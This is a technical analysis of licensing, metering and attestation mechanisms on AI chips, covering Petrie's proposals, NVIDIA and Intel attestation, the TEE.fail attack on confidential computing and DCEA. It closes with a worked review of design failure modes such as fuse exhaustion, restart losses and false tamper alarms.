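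Few complete systems have composability proofs. Even simple protocols take a lot of work to analyse rigorously, and early proofs for TLS left out renegotiation even though they were less general than universal composability (UC) proofs. Pass and colleagues reviewed work that used trusted hardware to build secure systems and found that most researchers had relied on heuristic or semi-formal arguments.

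## What licensing, metering and attestation each promise on an AI chip

To judge whether licensing, metering and attestation are safe together on one AI chip, a reviewer first has to write down what each guarantees alone and what it assumes. Attestation can be studied in existing products, because NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip) already produce signed reports. Licensing and tamper-resistant metering exist only as proposals, but two papers by James Petrie describe them in enough detail to examine.

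### Licensing through a firmware update

In early 2024 two groups of researchers proposed offline licensing, in which a chip can check its license without a network connection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, turned the idea into a minimal specification that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. A license is a small signed file, for example:

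```
device ID:   the chip that may use this license
license ID:  42
allowance:   10^15 clock cycles
signature:   made with the regulator's private key
```

A chip running at 2 GHz would use up this allowance in 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. The chip handles licenses as follows:

1. When it starts, it searches its permanent memory for a valid license. The device ID must match its own, the license ID must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance), and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
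2. If it finds no such license, it sends an error message requesting one and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the license ID as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license.

The device ID stops an owner from unlocking thousands of chips with one license, and the rising license ID stops him from using the same license twice. If the power fails between the two actions in step 3, the owner loses a license, but if their order were reversed, he might be able to use it again.

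The design promises that a chip does no more work than the regulator has allowed. This holds only if the chip runs the right firmware, which depends on two older mechanisms. Secure boot rejects firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. A rollback ratchet, a counter that can only increase, rejects signed firmware that predates the license check. The firmware also contains the regulator's public key, which the manufacturer's signature protects from changes. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could therefore replace the regulator's key or remove the license check.

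The record of used licenses must also be impossible to undo. Otherwise, an owner could copy the memory before using a license and later write back the old record, whose signature would still be valid. Petrie prefers to keep the record next to the rollback ratchet in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but nobody can restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare eFuse bits. At one fuse per license, 100 fuses would last five years only if each license covered at least 18 days.

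The meter in this design needs no permanent memory, and the chip loses any unused allowance when it is switched off. Keeping that allowance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner cannot.

Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could develop a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Petrie inferred that NVIDIA's H100 chip has the necessary hardware because its documentation mentions secure boot and rollback protection, though it was unclear how much secure memory was free. The design is meant to make physical attacks too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips, but it is not claimed to withstand them.

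### Licensing in thousands of circuits

An attacker who defeats a firmware check controls the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposed building the check into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block performs a simple but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion in an H100.

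Each block works independently:

1. When the power comes on, its allowance is zero.
2. It generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a license for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and adds the license's allowance to its own.
5. It subtracts one for every operation it performs and halts at zero.

In the 2024 design, the chip had to remember which licenses it had used. Here it doesn't need to, because a license for an old nonce does not match the new one. Petrie estimates how likely a nonce is to repeat by chance, assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day for five years. These numbers give 3.65 trillion licenses, a tenth of the paper's total, so the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10^26, even smaller than Petrie's estimate.

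Fresh nonces make the chip depend on a working connection to the authority. Under the 2024 design, an owner could store licenses in advance, and even hoard them in case the regulator stopped issuing more. With fresh nonces, the owner cannot obtain a license in advance for use after a restart, because the nonce does not exist yet. Every restart requires a new license for every block. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't immediately stop the chip, and backup channels such as satellite links.

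The authority's public key is built into each block's circuitry as mask ROM. No firmware update can replace it, so licensing no longer depends on the manufacturer's firmware key. But if a thief obtains the authority's private key, nobody can replace the matching public key on chips already sold. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign.

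The blocks rely on a random number generator, and an attacker who could make it repeat its output could reuse old licenses. Petrie sketches a version without a generator that forms each nonce from a block ID and a counter, but it needs about 2,000 one-time memory bits per block for five years of daily licenses. The layout must also leave no useful path through the chip that bypasses the blocks, and the factory must build the circuits as designed. To check both, Petrie recommends auditing the layout and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

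### Three architectures for metering

In both designs, the chip uses a meter to determine when its license has run out. The 2024 version counts clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip is in use. Cycle counts don't measure how much arithmetic the chip performed, which matters under some laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Such training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips. To compare a run with the threshold, a regulator would need an operation count from every chip and a way to tell which operations belonged to the run.

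Ansari distinguishes three architectures for on-chip metering. The first uses Petrie's distributed blocks, which provide redundancy but are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. The blocks can enforce a limit, but they send out nonces, not meter readings, so a regulator who wanted to know the total would need another way to collect it.

The second architecture, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), puts a separate guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers, counts operations and can avoid counting the same work twice. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through the guarantee processor.

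The third architecture uses counters that chips already have. The H100 counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips, mainly to help engineers find faults and improve performance. A designer could add logic that compares these counts with a limit set by a license. This is the cheapest approach, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined attacker, because firmware can access the counters, which were not designed to resist tampering. Ansari suggests using the counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and developing guarantee processors for international agreements.

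Ansari's readiness scale has four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. Ansari rates on-chip metering as a whole as requiring R&D, which means that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. This single rating covers all the metering architectures and doesn't show that the counters already exist in silicon and only their protection is missing. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips in use had the feature. Ansari also rates hardware off-switches such as Petrie's blocks as requiring R&D.

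On any architecture, a meter should never show less than the chip's real use. This requires that all the relevant work pass through the counter and that nobody can reset it, slow it down or intercept its signals. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests taking several readings, for example from different clocks on the chip, and canceling the remaining allowance if they disagree. An honest owner would then lose that allowance if one clock had a harmless fault.

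### What a GPU attestation report covers

Attestation on NVIDIA's GPUs is part of confidential computing, which extends a trusted execution environment to the GPU. The GPU includes the verifier's nonce in its signed report. NVIDIA fuses keys into each GPU at the factory, and certificates link the GPU's signature to NVIDIA.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the attestation report and how a verifier checks it. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the firmware and the driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected hashes for those versions, checks the signatures and compares each hash in the report with its expected value. If any hash differs, the GPU is not in the expected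 state.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the statements a verifier can make after these checks. They include the GPU's model and unique identifier, the versions of its driver and start-up firmware, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging facilities are enabled and whether the report contains the right nonce. Most of the others concern certificates and the lists of expected hashes. The list has no field for the program that ran on the GPU or the amount of computing it did, so a GPU that trained a model all week could return the same information as an idle one, apart from the identifier and nonce.

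The machine's main processor can supply some of what is missing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the processor signs a measurement of the software in a virtual machine at launch, and the GPU provides its own report. The remote party then knows which software started, but not everything it did afterwards, and joining the two reports securely is a separate problem. The setup also encrypts the links between GPUs in one system, so Ansari's statement that confidential computing does not yet support work on several GPUs is out of date for Blackwell.

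A designer can also add fields to the GPU's report. Petrie recommends including the rollback ratchet's value, to show that the chip can no longer run old firmware, and evidence that the owner has used licenses instead of hoarding them. The report could also include a meter reading. The signature would then show that a particular chip had reported the reading, but the reading would be only as reliable as the meter.

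Checks of a chip's location also rely on attestation. In one popular method, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with its authenticated identity. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This method adds the assumption that the key used to authenticate the reply is still inside the chip.

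Attestation can fail even when nobody has tampered with the chip. According to an NVIDIA advisory, a repair feature on Hopper GPUs permanently disables faulty memory channels, which changes the hardware measurements in the attestation report. Older drivers don't recognise the change, so a properly repaired GPU fails the check. A verifier may also be unable to finish a check without another company's service. Intel's Trust Authority, which checks reports for customers, can verify GPU evidence locally, but it still needs NVIDIA's service for the expected hashes and certificate status.

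Somebody then has to decide what to do about a failed or missing report. A customer can refuse to send confidential data to the GPU. Attestation alone does not switch the GPU off, so a designer who wants that has to connect the result to licensing or some other control.

### Products and bills in late 2026

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a combined system in use, but it cannot enforce anything on the chip. NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that helps data centres monitor their GPUs but cannot change how the GPUs operate. NVIDIA also said that its GPUs had no tracking hardware or kill switches.

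An open-source program on the customer's machine sends NVIDIA data on utilisation, power, temperature and errors, according to a post the company published in May 2026, when the service became generally available. The service also checks attestation reports daily or on demand, but only from the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors older Hopper chips, including the H100, without this check. The post describes device signatures for the attestation evidence but not for the utilisation figures, so those figures are weaker evidence of use than readings from a protected meter would be.

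NVIDIA tightened its requirements for using Fleet Intelligence in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced a wider requirement for neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. They will have to supply location information for US government audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, and the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed penalties or enforcement procedures, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026)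 adds that NVIDIA did not give a start date or say exactly how it will verify locations.

Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, and by November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final version. Congress had not yet passed that version.

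The act would not require licensing or metering on the chip. It would accept site inspections and sworn statements as alternatives to a signal from the chip and would not allow anyone to disable a diverted chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who once designed chips, wants to go further. In 2025 Reuters reported that he was planning a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting. Infobae reports that in November 2026 he announced a proposal for 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a license to operate and to check it before connecting. The outline does not mention a usage allowance, so it might require licensing without metering. The proposal has only been announced so far, and Petrie's two designs also exist only on paper.

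### Shared parts

If a manufacturer combined Petrie's 2024 design with attestation, licensing, metering and attestation would overlap a great deal. Licensing would need the meter to enforce an allowance. Licensing and metering would both run in firmware that the manufacturer signs, and attestation would also rely on the manufacturer for the GPU's certificate and the list of expected hashes. Licensing and attestation would both need a reliable device identity. The record of used licenses might share fuses with the rollback ratchet. If the attestation report included license use or meter readings, its accuracy would depend on the other two mechanisms.

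The 2025 design separates licensing from the firmware but ties it even more closely to metering, because each block contains both licensing and metering. The table compares the three mechanisms, using Petrie's designs for licensing and metering and NVIDIA's GPUs for attestation. To fail closed means to stop working when a check cannot be completed.

| | Licensing | Metering | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
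| Promise | The chip does no more work than the regulator has allowed | The count is never lower than the chip's real use | The report comes from a particular chip and correctly describes its firmware and settings |
| Assumptions | An accurate meter and no way around the check; in 2024, genuine firmware and a permanent record of used licenses; in 2025, nonces that never repeat | All relevant work passes the counter, and nobody can reset or slow it; in 2024, genuine firmware | A secret device key, a fresh nonce, honest measurement at start-up and a correct list of expected hashes |
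| Keys | Regulator's signing key; in 2024, also the manufacturer's firmware key | None of its own; in 2024, it relies on the manufacturer's firmware key | Device key; manufacturer's keys for certificates and expected hashes |
| Stored state | Regulator's public key; in 2024, also the device ID and highest license ID used; in 2025, the current nonce | Remaining allowance, lost at power-off | Device key and identity; hashes of firmware and settings |
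| Failure behaviour | Fails closed: no valid license, no computing | Chip or block halts at zero; in 2024, the chip may discard its allowance if readings disagree | Verifier gets a failed report or none; the chip can keep running unless another control stops it |
| Status in December 2026 | On paper | Ordinary counters exist; tamper-resistant metering is on paper | In commercial use, without workload or compute totals |

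## Combining processor and GPU attestation

Confidential computing for AI is the closest working system to layered chip governance because it bases one decision on signed evidence from two devices. The CPU, or main processor, isolates a virtual machine from everything else on the computer. The GPU has its own keys and signs its own report. In October 2025, researchers disclosed that they had passed off a genuine GPU report from one computer as evidence about another.

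### Two devices and two signatures

According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, a GPU can provide confidential computing only with a virtual machine that the CPU already protects, using a technology such as Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. These technologies keep out the hypervisor, the software a cloud operator uses to run its customers' virtual machines.

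Suppose that a hospital wants to send patient records to an AI model in such a virtual machine. The hospital is the relying party, the one that acts on the result of the check. With the Trust Authority service that Intel (2026) describes, the check works like this:

1. The CPU produces a signed report containing hashes of the software in the virtual machine. The report can also contain 64 bytes that this software chooses, such as the hash of a public key.
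2. The GPU signs its own report, which covers its firmware and settings and includes a nonce.
3. A program in the virtual machine sends both reports to Intel's service. The service verifies the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA, which returns a signed result.
4. Intel's service puts both results into one signed token.
5. The hospital compares the token with its policy. If everything matches, it encrypts the records with the virtual machine's public key and sends them.

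Each report has its own chain of keys. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe Intel's chain, in which one small Intel program signs the report and another certifies the first program's key, using a key specific to the processor. Simplified, the two chains are:

```
Intel  → processor's key → signing program's key → CPU report
NVIDIA → GPU's key → GPU report
```

The hospital can conclude from the CPU's attestation chain that approved software is running in a protected virtual machine, and from the GPU's chain that a genuine GPU in an approved state answered recently. It also needs to know that this virtual machine is using this GPU, which neither signature establishes. The hospital relies on the software in the virtual machine to check the GPU it is connected to and encrypt the traffic between them. The CPU's report identifies that software, so the hospital's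 trust in the connection depends on the CPU.

### A genuine report from another computer

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues obtained a CPU's attestation keys by physically compromising the machine, which let them sign reports for unprotected virtual machines. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

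The researchers could present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own without needing the GPU's keys. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running software in TDX virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any protection.

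In the hospital's case, a dishonest operator could run the model on an ordinary machine, forge the CPU's report and have a genuine GPU elsewhere sign the hospital's nonce. The GPU's signature, firmware and nonce would all be correct. The nonce proves that the GPU answered this request but does not identify the virtual machine that will receive the records. The TLS attacks exploited the same weakness, since a server accepted a genuine login without verifying whose connection it belonged to.

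### Whether this was a composition failure

The theft of the CPU's keys was not a composition failure, because an attacker, rather than another mechanism, broke the assumption that the keys were secret. If the keys had stayed secret, the hospital's reasoning could have been sound. A genuine CPU report would have identified the software in the virtual machine, and the hospital could have required software that checks any GPU itself before using it.

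The GPU's part in the failure is harder to classify. Its keys were safe, its report was accurate and NVIDIA's check gave the right answer. Neither the report nor the check showed that the GPU was working with the hospital's virtual machine. That assurance depended entirely on the CPU. An attacker had to defeat only one of the two manufacturers' signatures, even though they look like independent safeguards. The failure is best described as a compromised component whose effects spread further because nobody had bound the two reports together.

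Binding the GPU's report to the GPU's encrypted session with the virtual machine, by including a fingerprint of that session, would have limited the damage but not prevented it. The operator could no longer use a report from a GPU that was serving somebody else, but he could still connect a genuine GPU to his unprotected machine and obtain a report with the right fingerprint. The GPU could block this only by checking the CPU first, and a CPU report forged with stolen keys would pass that check too.

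### Tying a processor to its data centre

Rezabek and colleagues proposed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) in October 2025 to address a related gap. A CPU's report shows what software is running but not where the processor is, so a customer cannot tell whether the operator has physical access to it. DCEA adds evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), whose registers record what the server loads at start-up. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own data centres.

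Simply asking for both reports would leave the scheme open to what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack. An operator could run the virtual machine on his own hardware and forward every TPM request to an honest server in the cloud. The version of DCEA for customers who rent a whole server prevents this in four steps:

1. When the server starts, it records hashes of its hypervisor and other host software in the TPM's registers. This software includes a virtual TPM, a program that provides TPM functions to virtual machines.
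2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the registers have approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the matching public key.
3. The virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key into its own report, which the CPU signs.
4. The verifier checks that both reports are fresh, that the key hashes match, that the software measurements agree and that the TPM's certificate comes from the cloud provider.

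The third step binds the reports because the CPU's signature covers the key that signs the TPM evidence. Comparing the software measurements would not be enough, because they do not identify a machine. Rezabek and colleagues stress that two servers with identical software produce identical values.

Even the key hash seems to depend on the host software. If an approved cloud server answered TPM requests from outside, a virtual machine on another server could get the approved server's public key and put the right hash into its own report. A verifier should therefore approve only host software that limits TPM access to virtual machines on its own server.

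### What the DCEA proof covers

DCEA has a security proof in the global version of universal composability (UC), which allows for hardware that many protocols share. The ideal functionality is a trusted execution environment that can also prove its location. The proof shows that DCEA, running on an ordinary trusted execution environment, emulates this ideal one against any adversary that controls the host and is static, meaning that it must choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts. Informally, if the verifier accepts the combined evidence, the virtual machine and the TPM evidence come from the same physical platform.

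The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The CPU and the TPM are genuine, and nobody can forge their signatures.
- Nobody with physical access tampers with the server.
- The cloud provider issues certificates correctly.
- The hardware has no undiscovered flaws that an attacker could exploit, such as new speculative-execution attacks.

In a second version, for ordinary cloud customers, the provider also runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that this version is weaker because the binding depends on the provider operating both honestly.

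The first assumption excludes an attacker who already has a CPU's keys. Someone who extracted the keys from a processor at home could sign a report containing any key hash, including the hash for a server rented in the cloud. To prevent this, the verifier would also have to know which processors are in the data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users keep a list of approved CPUs located in secure places. Rezabek and colleagues recommend combining DCEA with Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an organisation signs a statement that a particular platform belongs to it. The attack would then work only with keys from a listed processor.

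Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype of DCEA on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and found that it added little delay. DCEA checks the platform when the virtual machine starts but does not monitor it afterwards, so a verifier has to repeat the check to notice later changes to the firmware or hypervisor. The protocol links a CPU to its server but does not cover GPUs. A designer could extend it by having the virtual machine add a hash of the GPU's public key to the report that the CPU signs. The verifier would then know which GPU the software had chosen, as long as the CPU's keys were still secret.

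### Two results in one token

Intel signs the processor and GPU results together in one token, which prevents anyone from replacing the GPU's result after the check. The signature does not prove that the two devices are linked. Intel's architecture allows the GPU to be on a remote server, and its sample token has no field showing that the GPU is on the same machine as the virtual machine or shares an encrypted session with it.

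The token contains an identifier for the CPU's platform and one for each GPU, and a request can cover up to eight GPUs. A relying party with a reliable inventory of the data centre could use these identifiers to check that those GPUs belong in that server. If it distrusts the operator, it would have to get the inventory from someone else.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for such tokens, initially for Microsoft's Azure cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. It was published through the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual draft, with no formal standing as a standard, and was due to expire on 22 November 2026 unless replaced.

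The draft contains a field called "ear_all_submods_bound", which records whether all the components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". This improves on Intel's sample token because it names the missing property and lets a relying party require it. But the field is optional, and the draft does not specify what evidence a verifier needs before writing "true". A shared nonce would not be enough, because an attacker can send the same nonce to two machines.

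A separate field records the purpose of the GPU's check, so that a relying party does not accept a result produced for another purpose. This is a form of domain separation.

Kostal and colleagues intend the relying party to release its secrets only if every component passes and all of them are bound together. They also make two assumptions about how the virtual machine operates:

- Its CPU and GPUs stay the same after the check. If an operator could plug in another GPU later, the token would no longer describe the system, so the platform has to block such changes or repeat the whole check.
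- The GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. This rules out much of the work for which people buy several GPUs, even though Blackwell systems can encrypt those links.

The draft's sample token also shows why a relying party should read more than the summary. The overall status is "affirming" and the binding field is "true", but the CPU's security status is "OutOfDate". The token is only an illustration, and a verifier's policy may reasonably tolerate an older version. But a hospital that checked only the first two fields would accept that policy without knowing it.

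### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' position

Neither Intel nor AMD regards the attack as a failure of its product. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

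This position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. Both companies had announced the limit before the attack, and their products still protect data from a compromised hypervisor. Rezabek (2026) points out that in a conventional cloud, one company usually owns the hardware and runs the host software, or the companies involved have contracts that a court can enforce. According to Chuang and colleagues, the manufacturers also had a practical reason for moving to a weaker form of memory encryption, which let them protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the form of encryption on existing processors.

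In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) rejects the manufacturers' argument and calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Chuang and colleagues found that many services use attestation as a substitute for trusting the operator, and some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid report join from any location. Operators had often dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work, but the researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in an earlier study.

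The manufacturers are right about what they promised, but Schneier's objection applies to anyone who needs protection from the machine's owner. A regulator who relies on attestation to control AI chips needs that protection, because the owner may keep the chips in his own building and have a strong reason to tamper with them. The regulator would need chips and processors that resist physical attack, or a trusted party to guard or inspect the buildings where they run.

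## A worked review of licensing, metering and attestation on one chip

This review is an original analysis of a chip design. Nobody has built the chip, so nobody has observed these failures in one, and a manufacturer might well fill some of the gaps while building it. The design is Petrie's firmware-based one from 2024, together with the attestation recommended there. Each license allows 10^15 clock cycles, as in Petrie's example. At an assumed clock speed of 1.7 GHz, a license lasts about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days.

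The nearest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives as an example of chip licensing already in use. Customers bought licenses to unlock features of Intel's server processors. According to Intel's documentation (2022), the processors could also count how long each feature had been in use and sign measurements of their license and meter records. The documentation describes no way for a processor to stop computing when a count reaches a limit. Intel's engineers faced some of the same problems, although TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project in November 2025 and no longer plans to support it.

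### A restart loses the remaining allowance

Letting the remaining allowance lapse at power-off is reasonable, because the owner then has no stored balance to alter. But if restarts come at random times, the owner loses an average of half a license, or 3.4 days, with each one.

Isolated faults would cost little. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If every interruption restarted one server, its chips would lose about 0.8% of their allowance:

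```
0.0023 restarts per day × 3.4 days lost = 0.0078
```

Only 5.6% of the interruptions in a run on 32,000 GPUs were system reboots, but operators also reboot servers to clear other faults. According to *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), they typically wait for the other jobs on a server to finish, restart the server and check whether the faulty GPU has recovered.

Restarting a whole site is more serious. A power cut at a site with 16,384 chips would destroy about 56,000 chip-days of allowance, and every chip would need a new license at the same time. Firmware updates also often require a restart, so an owner partway through a license has a reason to delay a security fix.

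If the chip signed its balance and saved it in ordinary flash memory, honest owners would lose less of their allowance. But a dishonest owner could keep replaying a record from when the balance was nearly full, and so use one license forever.

Designers of trusted execution environments face the same problem. The usual defence, which *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes, is a counter that can only increase. Each time the chip saves its balance, it raises the counter and includes the new value in the record. After a restart, it rejects any record that does not match the counter. If the power fails after the counter goes up but before the record is saved, the chip cannot distinguish the failure from an attack. The Ariadne protocol, which *Recalling a Witness* (2017) analyses, avoids this by saving the new record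 first, numbered with the counter's next value. If the chip keeps the previous record until the counter has gone up, one of the two will always match.

The chip's meter should also deduct each hour from the balance before the work starts. If the chip saved its balance only after each hour, an owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and restart from the last saved balance, so those 59 minutes would never be deducted. With deduction in advance, cutting the power gains the owner nothing, though an honest owner could lose up to an hour in an accidental interruption.

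Hourly deductions would take 43,800 counter steps in five years, which is far too many for fuses. According to *CRISP* (2024), the replay-protected memory block in a common type of flash storage is a better choice than the counters in Intel's SGX and in Trusted Platform Modules, which are slow and wear out much sooner. The chip and the storage would have to authenticate each other, or the owner could swap in another storage chip with an older balance.

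For planned restarts, a receipt would be enough. The chip would set its meter to zero and sign a statement of how much allowance it had given up, and the regulator would add that amount to the next license. The chip would need no new memory, but the regulator would have to make sure that nobody redeems a receipt twice.

### Licenses and firmware versions compete for fuses

Recording used licenses in fuses prevents replay but limits how many licenses a chip can ever use. Five years of continuous use takes about 268:

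```
5 × 365 days ÷ 6.8 days per license ≈ 268
```

With one fuse per license, the chip needs 268 fuses, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds are free. Every restart also uses up a license, so a chip that restarted once a day would need 1,825 fuses. The rollback ratchet may also need some of the free fuses.

Suppose a chip has 200 spare fuses. Even if it never restarts, it will use them all in about 3.7 years. It may then receive a valid new license with no blank fuse left to record it, and Petrie does not specify what the chip should do. If the chip accepts the license anyway, the owner can reuse that license after every restart. If the chip refuses, it becomes useless to an owner who has followed all the rules.

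The ratchet can fail at the same time. If someone discovers a flaw in the firmware, the manufacturer can release a corrected version, but the chip has no fuse left to rule out the old one. An owner who wanted to keep the flawed version could deliberately use up the fuses by restarting often and requesting more licenses. Licensing and the ratchet would each work as designed, but neither design reserves fuses for the other.

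The designer could reserve 50 of the 200 fuses for the ratchet. The other 150 would last five years only if each license covered at least 12.2 days. But longer licenses would raise the average loss at a restart to about six days, and a stolen chip would run longer before it stopped. The licensing team therefore cannot choose the license length without consulting the firmware and data-centre operations teams.

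The regulator should also know when fuses are running short. Intel's processors kept license data in memory that supported a limited number of updates, and they set a warning flag at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit. They also limited how many licenses a customer could install between power cycles. An AI chip could report its number of remaining blank fuses in the attestation report, which would also expose deliberate waste.

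If a chip has no suitable memory at all, Petrie suggests using fresh nonces, as the 2025 design does.

### Power management looks like tampering

Canceling the allowance when the chip's clocks disagree is harsh, but without any penalty for failed attempts, an attacker could keep trying to tamper with the meter until one succeeded.

However, the clocks on a healthy GPU don't keep a fixed ratio. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) explains that an H100 has a power budget of about 700 watts and lowers its frequency as it nears that limit. According to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), operators can also lock the clock of the computing cores while the memory keeps its rated speed, or set a power limit and let the driver choose the clock. Similar power management in ordinary processors made Hertzbleed possible.

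Suppose that an operator saves electricity by running the cores at 1.2 GHz for a day, and that the check uses a fixed clock to work out how many cycles there should have been at 1.7 GHz:

```
counted:   1.2 GHz × 86,400 seconds = 1.04 × 10^14 cycles
expected:  1.7 GHz × 86,400 seconds = 1.47 × 10^14 cycles
```

The count is 29% too low, so a check that tolerates a 5% difference will cancel a valid license. A cloud customer could cause this by running a program that pushes the chip to its power limit, and the owner would lose the allowance.

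Even if each chip had a false alarm only once every ten years, a cluster of 16,384 chips would have about 4.5 a day. Each could stop the whole training run, because the machines have to work in step. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on a cluster of up to that size, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about 7.8 a day. The false alarms would increase that number by more than half.

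Raising the tolerance to 30% would prevent this false alarm, but an attacker could then hide almost 30% of the chip's use. Having the power-management hardware record every frequency change would be safer. If the chip spent half the day at each speed, the expected count would be 1.25 × 10^14 cycles, and the tolerance could stay small. The record would have to come from hardware, because the owner controls the driver and could make it report false frequencies.

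Another repair is to put two counters in different places on the same clock. They should agree at any frequency, although they would not detect tampering with the signal before it reached either counter. The chip could also impose a milder penalty by freezing the allowance until the regulator had seen a signed report of the mismatch. An attacker would still have a stopped chip, and the regulator could release the allowance after a false alarm.

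### Renewal needs a report from a chip that may not compute

To discourage hoarding, the regulator requires an attestation report before issuing more licenses. Together with the ban on unlicensed computing, this rule may lock out a chip whose meter has reached zero and that has no stored license, because the chip needs a license to compute, a report to get the license, and some computation to produce the report.

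Whether the chip is stuck depends on what counts as computation. An unlicensed chip has to check the signature on its next license, so it must be able to run some code. Petrie does not list the other functions that should keep working.

Attestation could probably continue on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs while a license check blocked AI work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes two separate processors inside these GPUs. The Foundation Security Processor performs attestation, according to a 2023 talk the paper cites, and the GPU System Processor manages the GPU's resources. The check could therefore leave the security processor running. But the driver's secure session with the GPU connects to the GPU System Processor, so if the check stopped that processor completely, the chip might be able to sign a report but not deliver it.

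Firmware updates raise the same question. Suppose the regulator stops licensing a firmware version with a known flaw. A chip with that version and an empty meter has to install the new version before it can get a license. If installation requires a working license, the owner can't repair the chip on site. This mostly harms the owner, but it also harms anyone whose training run included the chip. The regulator might also come under pressure to issue emergency licenses without a report, which would defeat the purpose of requiring reports.

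The specification should list the functions that work without a license: loading a license, signing and sending reports, and installing signed firmware. A reviewer then has to check that nobody could do useful AI work with these functions. The regulator's procedure also needs an exception for new chips, which have no used licenses to report.

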